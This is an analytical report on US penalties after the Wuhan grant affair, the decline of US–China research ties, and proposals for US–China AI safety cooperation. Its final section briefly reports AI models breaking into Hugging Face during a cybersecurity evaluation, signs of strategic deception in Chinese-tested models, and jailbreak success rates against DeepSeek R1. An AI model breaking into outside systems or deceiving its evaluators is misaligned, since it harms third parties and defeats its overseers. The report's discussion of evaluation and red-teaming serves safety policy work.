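### Accountability or a campaign against scientists

People who see the penalties as overdue accountability object mainly to how long they took. EcoHealth broke its reporting rules in 2019 and kept receiving federal money until 2024. Senator Ron Johnson complained before the contempt vote that, six years after the pandemic began, the country had not had "a reckoning of what happened". David Morens's guilty plea showed that at least one official had hidden records.

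The Biden administration suspended and debarred EcoHealth, which also supports this view. The administration had no interest in proving Trump right about Wuhan, so its decision is strong evidence against Daszak's claim that he was simply the victim of a partisan campaign. He has called the House hearings anti-science, anti-China and "McCarthyite", after the anti-communist investigations of the 1950s.

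The events of 2026 fit Daszak's description better. In June, prosecutors charged Vincent Munster, an NIH virologist in Montana, and his colleague Claude Kwe with conspiring to smuggle mpox samples from the Republic of Congo and lying to border agents. FBI tests confirmed that the virus in the samples was inactivated and could not infect anyone. Senator Sheehy of Montana nevertheless welcomed the charges, saying the two scientists had "betrayed the public's trust" (Office of Senator Sheehy, 2026). Neither man has been convicted.

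A dozen scientists told KFF Health News that any offence seemed to concern paperwork and posed no threat to the public. Daniel Jernigan, a former head of the infectious disease centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, agreed that travellers must carry the right documents, but he remembered only reprimands for such lapses, no arrests. Kim Hasenkrug, a retired colleague of Munster's, worried that the case would help opponents of valuable research and make even sympathetic people distrustful.

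The US government has also acted against people with looser links to Wuhan. In May 2026 HHS told Ralph Baric, a coronavirus expert at the University of North Carolina, that it was halting his federal funding over a "pattern of deception" in his communications with NIH, an accusation he denies. NIAID leaders who had worked under Fauci have also had to leave their posts. Scientific American reports that three of them received offers of reassignment with no explanation.

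Statements by senior officials make it harder to treat these cases as unrelated. Navarro, now a senior adviser to Trump, said on television in June 2026 that Fauci had "the blood of millions of people on his hands". A prosecutor may have good evidence against a particular scientist, but scientists who hear such statements will reasonably wonder whether the case began with evidence or with politics.

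### Penalties for breaches and for association

The two readings are easier to assess one penalty at a time.

| Who | Penalty | What supports it | What remains unproven or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoHealth, April 2020 | Termination of the grant | No breach cited | Whether the Wuhan institute released the virus |
| EcoHealth and Daszak, 2024–2025 | Suspension, then a five-year ban | A report nearly two years late; laboratory records never supplied | Whether the Year 5 experiment crossed the growth limit |
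| Wuhan institute, 2023 | Ten-year ban | Refusal to provide records or answer HHS | Whether it broke biosafety rules |
| Morens, 2026 | Conviction for conspiracy | His guilty plea | His sentence |
| Baric, 2026 | Loss of federal funding | HHS's allegation of deception | The allegation itself |
| Munster and Kwe, 2026 | Criminal charges and suspension from work | Alleged false statements and missing documents | The charges, which no court has tried |
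| Fauci, 2026 | Committee contempt vote | His refusal to answer | Whether the Constitution allowed him to refuse |
| Three NIAID leaders | Removal from their posts | No reason given | Whether their work under Fauci was the reason |

EcoHealth was debarred and Morens was convicted for their own conduct, and both penalties would be justified even if the virus came from the market. The April 2020 grant termination is the clearest penalty for association, because NIH acted on a suspicion about another institution and cited no breach by EcoHealth. The removal of the NIAID leaders looks similar, although their reassignment was unexplained and may have had ordinary causes.

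The remaining cases are harder to classify. If the charges against Munster and Kwe are true, the two men broke rules that matter in a laboratory handling deadly viruses. But the response may still have been disproportionate, since Jernigan's experience suggests that officials would once have handled such an offence without an arrest. Stanley Perlman, a virologist at the University of Iowa, advised colleagues to check with their institutions that their paperwork is in perfect order.

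Even if the debarment was justified, it also ended federal support for staff and partners who had never worked on the Wuhan grant, because it covered EcoHealth as an organisation. The agreement that EcoHealth proposed in 2024 might have spared some of them, but it would have left public money with an organisation that had failed to meet its basic reporting duties.

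## What happened to other US–China research

Most American scientists who lost Chinese partners had no connection with EcoHealth or bat viruses. Many lost them before COVID-19 appeared, because the US government was already investigating researchers' ties to China. The Wuhan affair later gave NIH and Congress further reasons to restrict foreign work, and some of the new rules affected partners in countries that had no part in the dispute.

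### Investigations that began before the pandemic

In August 2018 NIH warned more than 10,000 institutions that foreign governments were trying to exploit American research. It then asked universities about individual scientists who might have hidden foreign jobs or grants. Science magazine reported in March 2023 that these inquiries had covered 246 scientists, of whom 103 lost their jobs. About nine in ten cases involved China.

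The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but it also charged academics with failing to declare Chinese ties. Agents arrested one of them, the MIT engineer Gang Chen, in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia et al., 2024) uses the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 to study the effects of the NIH investigations. It compares scientists who had worked with partners in China with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After the investigations began, the output of scientists with partners in China fell relative to that of the other group, and the gap was wider when the study accounted for the papers' impact. The decline was steepest in fields that had relied most on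 NIH money and Chinese partners. The comparison controls for shocks that hurt all international work equally, including much of the pandemic, but not for shocks specific to China, such as the China Initiative or the long closure of China's borders.

Some of the main results in *Building a Wall Around Science*, by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues (2024), come from before the pandemic. The study used CVs and publication records to compare how ethnically Chinese researchers and others fared as tensions rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who came became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent. Chinese scientists also cited American work less, though Americans did not cite Chinese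 work less. The study measures the overall effect of the tensions and does not separate the effects of prosecutions, visa rules and hostile talk. The productivity loss is small so far, but Glennon expects such losses to last. R&D World quotes her as saying that losing a collaborator does permanent harm to a researcher's productivity.

Fear probably explains part of this. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. The respondents were volunteers, and frightened people may have been more likely to respond. There was also no earlier survey to compare the results with.

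China's scientists suffered too. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) found that the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans fell after the China Initiative began. People who see science mainly as a contest with China may consider that a success.

### NIH's new rules for foreign partners

NIH first responded to the failures in Wuhan with narrow changes. In January 2024 it began requiring subaward agreements to give the American grantee access to a foreign partner's laboratory notebooks and data at least once a year. Under that rule, EcoHealth would probably have had most of the disputed notebooks before the outbreak. NIH also set up its computer system to withhold the next round of money from certain grantees until it had received and accepted their progress reports.

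NIH (2025) made a much broader change on 1 May 2025, when it stopped issuing any award that included a subaward to a foreign institution, in any country. It had issued about 3,700 foreign subawards the year before, for work such as malaria research, according to Eos' *NIH Bans U.S. Scientists from Funding New International Partnerships*. NIH said it would not rewrite existing grants "at this time", but the halt also covered non-competing continuations, the yearly instalments of grants already under way. A scientist whose instalment was due could move the foreign work to the United States or, if that was impossible, negotiate an end to the project. The Transmitter's *International scientific collaboration is more necessary yet more challenging than ever* describes confusion among scientists who had to choose before NIH had published its replacement system. In July 2025 NIH offered an alternative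 for projects with human subjects.

NIH's main reason for ending subawards to foreign recipients was that some grantees did not report their subawards accurately, which was one of EcoHealth's failings. In a separate statement, NIH (2025) cited GAO reports, concerns in Congress and inconsistencies in its own records. It did not mention Wuhan, but Fierce Biotech's *NIH tightens reins on subawards, ending the process for foreign recipients* notes that subawards had faced greater scrutiny since the start of the pandemic.

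NIH director Jay Bhattacharya says he found a GAO report about poor oversight of foreign collaborations when he joined the agency. *Foreign collaboration* (27 UNIHTED, 2026), a newsletter critical of him, replies that GAO had already closed the matter because of the 2024 changes. That is a good answer on notebooks and late reports, but it doesn't address unreported subawards, so NIH still had a problem to fix. NIH could have enforced the reporting rule to fix it, without stopping funding first.

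NIH set out the replacement in a later notice (NIH, 2025). An American institution submits one application for the whole project, with a separate component for each foreign partner. Reviewers score the project as a whole and ask whether each partner offers talent, resources, populations or conditions that are not readily available in the United States. If NIH funds the project, it makes a separate grant directly to each foreign institution, which answers to NIH for its own spending and compliance. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, the new system applies to applications submitted from 25 May 2026, more than a year after the halt.

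NIH can now see where its money goes and has the direct legal relationship with the foreign laboratory that it lacked in Wuhan. But a direct grant does not get NIH into a laboratory if the foreign government refuses access, and NIH has taken on supervision that it used to leave to grantees. Direct grants are also of little use to scientists with partners in China, because the July 2026 policy on risky pathogen research bars federal money for life-science research there.

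NIH's scrutiny now extends to work that involves no foreign payment. In May 2026 Science's *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* (2026) reported that parts of NIH were privately telling grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, even if all the research was done in the United States. Days later, NIH's *Reminder* (2026) said the agency had not changed its definition of foreign work, which already covered most co-authorship with foreign scientists. Grantees must report a foreign co-author as soon as they know of one. Still, a researcher who now has to ask permission first may decide that a joint paper isn't worth the trouble.

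### Bans on Chinese institutions

Outside NIH, most of the restrictions single out China, a few other countries or named institutions, and several are not yet in force.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment, 2011 | Bars NASA and the White House science office from spending on bilateral work with China unless a law authorises it | In force; Congress has kept renewing it |
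| SAFE Research Act, 2025 | Would deny federal research money to scientists who work with "hostile foreign entities" | Passed the House; left out of the final defence bill |
| BIOSECURE Act, 2025 | Bars federal contracts and grants to certain biotechnology companies from rival states | Law, as part of the same defence bill |
| Government-wide grants rule, May 2026 | Would extend restrictions like the Wolf Amendment's to all federal grants | On hold until 11 December |
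| National Science Foundation ban, July 2026 | Would bar funded scientists from working with institutions on US restricted lists | Planned for fiscal year 2027 |
| Pentagon audits, 2026 | Made 30 universities review their foreign ties | More than 80 collaborations ended |

The SAFE Research Act goes furthest in tying scientists' funding to their choice of collaborators. Its text, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Moolenaar, 2025), covers applicants who are affiliated with a hostile entity or whose collaborators are. Applicants would have to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The House had voted to bar research such as a study in which the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities analysed 8,575 tumours to find new targets for immunotherapy, BioCentury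 (2025) reported. The Association of American Universities opposed the act, and negotiators dropped it. They also dropped a proposed three-year bar on defence-funded lead scientists who worked with foreign entities of concern, AIP reported. A House draft from May 2026 would let agencies waive limits on joint research for a scientific or public health purpose that they could not reasonably achieve otherwise.

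The government-wide rule, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) from the White House budget office (OMB), would stop grantees from using federal money, including money for overheads and travel, to support joint work with "covered" countries or entities. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney explains that these include foreign adversaries and bodies affiliated with their military, intelligence or security services. An agency head could allow an exception for work that posed no security risk and served the national interest, and scientists could still use private money. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), objected that terms such as "national interest" have no objective criteria.

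Congress suspended the rule in a stopgap spending law that passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The law also kept the government open, and the rule would change the terms of every federal grant, so the margins don't show how many members support collaboration with China. A Washington Post analysis of 50,000 comments on the rule found that about 88 per cent were negative, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times. Most people who comment on a grants rule depend on grants, so the comments are also weak evidence of wider public opinion.

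The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of America's basic research outside medicine. It had previously decided case by case whether to allow joint projects with listed institutions, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). NSF's letter of 8 July, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, said that no safeguards were sufficient for such projects. The ban would also apply to the listed institutions' employees. SEJ's news digest *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) described the ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions.

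NSF later removed the parts of its draft grant guidance that rested only on the OMB rule, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by the biologists' association AIBS. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported on 4 December that research groups still think the remaining restrictions could discourage work that benefits the United States.

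The Pentagon told universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP credits these reviews with protecting American technological dominance (*Moolenaar*, 2026). The number of terminated partnerships is a poor measure of that protection because it does not show how many had put anything sensitive at risk.

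### The science agreement

The US and Chinese governments still have a formal agreement to cooperate on science, first signed in 1979. It sets general terms for joint work but does not commit either side to pay for any. In the 1990s, American and Chinese health agencies jointly studied nearly 250,000 women and found that folic acid pills greatly reduce the risk of serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

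The US–China Science and Technology Agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On 13 December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years, backdated to August, but limited it to basic research between government agencies. The new version adds protections for researchers' safety, intellectual property and data sharing. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, which in US policy include AI. American critics of renewal had worried mainly about technology reaching China's military and about unequal access to data, so the Wuhan affair was at most a secondary reason for narrowing the agreement.

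### Control against visibility

The best argument for the restrictions is that American money and knowledge reached institutions that the United States could not inspect. The missing notebooks are one example, and Duke University's subaward to a Chinese military academy is another. Universities are badly placed to notice this, and they have a financial interest in keeping their grants. A ban on listed institutions is also easier to follow than a rule that requires each university to judge a partner's military links.

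Yet cutting ties leaves the United States knowing less about Chinese laboratories. American officials know about the disputed virus experiments because NIH helped pay for them and EcoHealth eventually reported the results. If China had paid for everything, there would have been no progress report and no tenfold limit. The reporting was slow and incomplete, but without it the United States would depend on its intelligence agencies or whatever the scientists in Wuhan chose to publish.

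US–China cooperation on disease surveillance also shrank. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 in the years before the pandemic. An American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency left in July 2019, months before the outbreak. Nobody can know whether she would have heard about the first cases early, and Chinese officials might have kept her out. But the US government lost a possible source of early information when she left, which was before the Wuhan grant became controversial.

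These arguments support looser rules for fieldwork and outbreak reporting, which have to happen in China, than for projects that an American laboratory could do alone. Broad bans cover both unless an official grants an exception, and after the Wuhan controversy few officials will want to be responsible for granting one.

### How much the Wuhan affair explains

The controversy cannot have caused the losses of 2018 and 2019. From 2020, its effect is hard to separate from other causes. China kept its borders nearly closed until January 2023, and its 2021 data security law made it harder to send research data abroad. The number of authors declaring both American and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20 per cent in three years, according to a 2022 analysis for Nature, but those years include the investigations, prosecutions and pandemic. None of the studies described here isolates the effect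 of the Wuhan dispute.

The reasons officials gave are a better guide to the newer rules. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and sponsored the SAFE Research Act, justified it by citing his investigations of defence-funded research, joint institutes and Chinese graduate students. OMB used the Wolf Amendment, which is older than the Wuhan grant, as the basis for its ban. It mentioned gain-of-function laboratories only in a list of wasteful spending, alongside diversity programmes. Rivalry with China would probably have produced most of these measures even if the pandemic had begun somewhere else.

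NIH's requirement for yearly access to notebooks, by contrast, addresses what went wrong in Wuhan almost point by point, and NIH justified its halt on foreign subawards with a reporting failure that EcoHealth had made notorious. The ban on life-science funding in China also grew out of the dispute over dangerous virus research. It is fair to blame the affair for much of foreign partners' loss of biomedical funding since May 2025, but for little of the earlier fall in joint work with China. The scientific harm from the later losses will take years to appear in publications, and much of it will probably fall on laboratories outside China.

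## Proposals for US–China cooperation on AI safety and evaluation

While American agencies were cutting research ties with China in 2026, the two governments began talking about AI again. By December they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they had published almost nothing about how the dialogue or the warnings would work. Researchers have made more detailed proposals. Most want the two countries to start small, but they disagree about how much technical knowledge Americans can safely share.

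### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in May to open a dialogue, but it did not begin until September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. That week the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for something similar. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted governments to start with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's promises.

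The Washington summit later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. But both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while Beijing called it the AI dialogue.

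Bessent came closest to endorsing joint work on evaluation in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents were serious enough to report, or what should happen after a warning. Without a reporting threshold, either government can decide that an embarrassing incident does not qualify.

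Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). He also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held the session planned for November.

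An American laboratory can't rely much on these announcements. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" A project that began in November with his administration's approval could lose that approval within weeks.

### Official talks have lapsed before

The two governments' previous AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced little. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, which MacCarthy and Schonander call a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

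That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries until the 2026 summits, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva channel did not continue under the new administration in Washington, and more than two years passed before the governments talked again.

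American and Chinese researchers kept working together on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and stayed ahead. But Americans wrote most of their AI safety papers without foreign co-authors. The figures also stop before 2023, so they don't reflect the latest restrictions on joint research.

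Unofficial talks have grown too. Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, in which experts meet without representing their governments. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has published joint statements, and participants at its Venice meeting suggested research on ways to verify claims about AI systems. The United States and China were also among the 30 countries that, with the European Union and the United Nations, contributed to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of published research.

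Officials can use a review of published research to learn what scientists already know, and no one has to give a rival's experts access to a model. The British and American AI safety institutes went much further in 2024 by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The American and Chinese governments do not appear to have done anything comparable.

### Four risks in four kinds of research

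Bucknall and colleagues give the most systematic guide to what the two countries could safely do together. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a shared goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. For example, the two countries could coordinate by agreeing that each will test its own models for the same dangers, or collaborate by testing one model together, which usually reveals more.

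They then rate four areas of research against the four risks described earlier. One risk, often called capability leakage, is that sharing knowledge helps a rival more than the country that shares it. Another is exposing sensitive information, which need not be about AI. For example, a study of how AI could attack a country's power grid may need details of the grid's weaknesses.

| Area of research | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a bad actor an opening |
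|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols score best because they put existing knowledge into an agreed form. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and criteria for judging a company's safety plan. The main danger is that a country will use the process to write standards that favour its own companies.

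Verification mechanisms are technical methods for checking claims, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. The two sides can agree in advance on what an inspector may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A partner might hide a flaw in a jointly designed mechanism to fake compliance later, but open development and rewards for finding flaws would make that harder.

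Infrastructure means the hardware and software that researchers use. A shared computing cluster that runs safety experiments could also train a military system.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, with the benefits left for later work. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, so the table is a poor guide to what the Chinese government would find risky. Methods for inspecting data centres may look fairly safe to a Western researcher but much less safe to a government that dislikes foreign inspectors.

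### Why evaluations rank among the harder areas

To learn whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator has to find the most it can do, because a weak test may miss the danger. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and good elicitation methods are useful to any developer. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Evaluators adopted the instruction, and developers built it into some later products.

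A good test for a dangerous capability can also help someone develop that capability. RAND warns that a developer who wants a model that can break into computer networks can use a cyberattack test to measure progress, or even to train the model.

Some tests also depend on secrets that have little to do with AI. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need to know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like. Sharing the test with a rival could reveal that knowledge. If the two countries test a model together, the visiting evaluators may also need special access to the model and the systems around it.

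Many evaluations carry much less risk. Researchers could jointly study whether models make false or biased statements, how well they work in different languages, or whether a model scored well only because its training data included the test questions. They could also study the theory of evaluation, which Bucknall and colleagues consider less likely to leak anything sensitive about current systems. The table's single row for evaluations covers all of this as well as tests for weapons knowledge, so it is a poor guide to the risk of any particular project. Joint research on the statistics of testing is probably closer in risk to protocols, while a joint biological weapons test looks riskier than anything in the table.

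The framework's four risks all concern a rival's gains or a partner's misconduct. It also leaves out the danger that testing a capable AI agent poses to third parties, even if both partners are honest. This danger became obvious in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The evaluator METR reported the incident in August.

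### Avoiding technical subjects

RAND proposes keeping engagement mostly non-technical. It cites the precedent of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union, because both countries would be safer if neither could launch a weapon by accident. Earlier contact between their experts had made this easier. RAND therefore favours getting to know Chinese AI experts now, even without an ambitious goal, so that the two countries can cooperate in a future emergency.

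But American officials refused to share such locks with Pakistan, fearing that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it felt more confident in controlling them. RAND sees a similar danger in AI, where better "seatbelts and brakes" may let Chinese developers "drive faster and more dangerously". China's armed forces might adopt AI systems that were slightly safer but still unreliable. Research into how models work internally has also occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of advanced chips.

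RAND prefers topics such as risk management, incident reporting, how to run a safety institute, and the "red lines" at which a model's behaviour should cause alarm. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting. All three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required it in some form, while American officials were still discussing how to do it.

One objection is that Chinese researchers will discover most safety methods anyway. RAND accepts this but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. RAND's argument has grown stronger now that AI does more of the research at leading companies, although it applies mainly to new and unpublished methods.

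The weakness of the non-technical approach is that red lines need tests. The two countries might agree that no model should help a novice make a biological weapon, and still disagree about whether a particular model does. They will eventually have to discuss how to test models for this.

### Sharing how to look for risks

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the US and China share their methods for finding AI risks but keep their findings private, so that neither reveals its most sensitive details.

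Their main example is red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safety controls. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to set up such experiments, when to use other AI models as testers, and how to test models that browse the internet or write code. They would not share the specific tricks that make a model misbehave.

Knight and Singer apply the same rule to laboratory studies of biological risk. In one design, people with different levels of expertise work in a secure laboratory, and researchers measure whether an AI model helps them make a dangerous compound faster or more accurately than published literature would. The countries could agree on security rules and on harmless substitutes for dangerous experiments. They would not share the biological knowledge that would make a model unsafe, or the methods experts use to get help from the model.

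The two sides would discuss safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use. Anything that requires access to a model's inner workings would be off-limits.

They argue that China has the greater need. They cite US government research in which common methods of defeating safety controls got harmful responses from DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. The American agency that made the comparison has an interest in the result, but the gap is very large. Anyone can download the DeepSeek model, so Americans have a direct reason to want it safer.

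This is the best of the proposals for evaluation research, because it lets experts discuss serious tests without giving a rival access to a model. But methods are hard to separate from findings. A team that explains how it uses AI models to attack other models is describing a technique that a developer or a hacker could use. Even the choice of a harmless substitute for a dangerous experiment can reveal which step matters. Someone with enough expertise to recognise revealing details would have to review each exchange beforehand.

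The proposal also has a drawback. If an American team discovers that a widely used type of model can help with a weapon and keeps the result secret, Chinese developers will be unaware of a danger that could also reach Americans. The incident channel might handle the most urgent cases, if the governments ever agree on its purpose.

### What former negotiators think can work

In 2026, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked thirteen people for the newsletter ChinaTalk which topics an official US–China dialogue should cover. Seven were former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six took part in Track II or other AI safety work. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

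Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials were much less hopeful than the Track II group, with lower expectations for nearly every topic. They gave only two topics a feasibility above 50 per cent: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
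- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups
- nuclear risk

Thirteen people recruited through one author's contacts and their referrals cannot represent either profession, and Kimmel did not poll any Chinese officials. The gap between the groups is still informative, because the former officials had seen American talks with China fail. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then the House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a special telephone link, but China's military did not connect the call. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way when it is most needed.

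The poll results are also in tension with the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues. Weapons risks ranked near the top of the poll because both governments fear them, but evaluating those risks is also most likely to expose sensitive knowledge. The topics Washington and Beijing agree on most easily are therefore among the hardest for scientists to study together. Kimmel would begin with a working group that exchanges basic information and moves on to technical cooperation only later.

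The more ambitious *Plan A* envisages countries declaring their computing power and agreeing to pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel doubts that China would accept, because it may see such a deal as an attempt to contain its rise.

### Chinese positions

Chinese officials generally speak more warmly about AI cooperation than Trump does. After the May summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leading AI powers needed to work together, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) in the state-run China Daily. In September, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

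In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition, and found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official AI talks. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, which has named cyberattacks and biological misuse as shared dangers. The center also warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, which is a good reason to set up an incident channel.

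The Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead. It sees Track II talks as a way to build expert agreement that can later support official negotiations.

China has also begun the kind of testing that cooperation would need. According to Knight and Singer, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institution, evaluated 18 large language models in July 2025 across seven areas of serious risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several might engage in strategic deception. That September, the Chinese authorities updated a national safety framework, which warns that AI could make weapons easier to develop and that open-source models make it easier for misuse to spread. But Knight and Singer think China lacks the technical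 infrastructure to measure catastrophic risks properly, because its regulators long concentrated on politically sensitive content.

The main Chinese complaint is that Washington uses safety as an excuse to hold China back. Kimmel cites a state media article that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. In July, China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

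Knight and Singer recommend involving Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab because their researchers understand the technology and are close to the government. That closeness makes them useful for passing messages to officials, but it also means Beijing can probably end their participation whenever it wants.

### The case against cooperation

American sceptics see China itself as the main AI risk. Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). On that view, the harm from even a small contribution to Chinese AI could outweigh the benefits of any safety agreement.

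Others, Kimmel writes, expect Beijing to concede nothing and to use long negotiations to delay change and look like a responsible power. They cite China's poor record on earlier cyber and trade commitments, and Chinese companies' use of American models' answers to train their own. In 2015 the two countries promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise was short-lived, and it was unenforceable because it depended on proving intent, which neither country trusted the other to judge.

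The two sides may also use the same words differently. Xi's calls for "secure and controllable" AI can mean protecting users from harm, or protecting China's technology and political system from foreign threats.

The argument about helping a rival is a strong reason not to share new elicitation methods or access to an unreleased model, but a much weaker reason not to discuss published research, which Chinese scientists can read anyway. Kimmel accepts many of the sceptics' complaints but argues that shared dangers remain, and that disputes such as chip controls belong in the economic talks. Keeping the two sets of talks separate will be difficult because Bessent and He also handle trade.

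A joint project with a famous American university gives a Chinese institution legitimacy, no matter what the partners share or how harmless the research is. This was part of the Human Rights Foundation's objection to work with laboratories tied to state surveillance. Technical precautions cannot answer that objection, so the American side has to choose its partners carefully and accept that some people will object to any institution the Chinese government controls.

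### Export controls and shared testing

US law already limits what a joint project could do. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, restricts such rentals. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

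The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Beijing therefore has a strong reason to bring up chips whenever the two governments discuss safety. MacCarthy and Schonander list the connection between the dialogue and chip controls among the unresolved questions.

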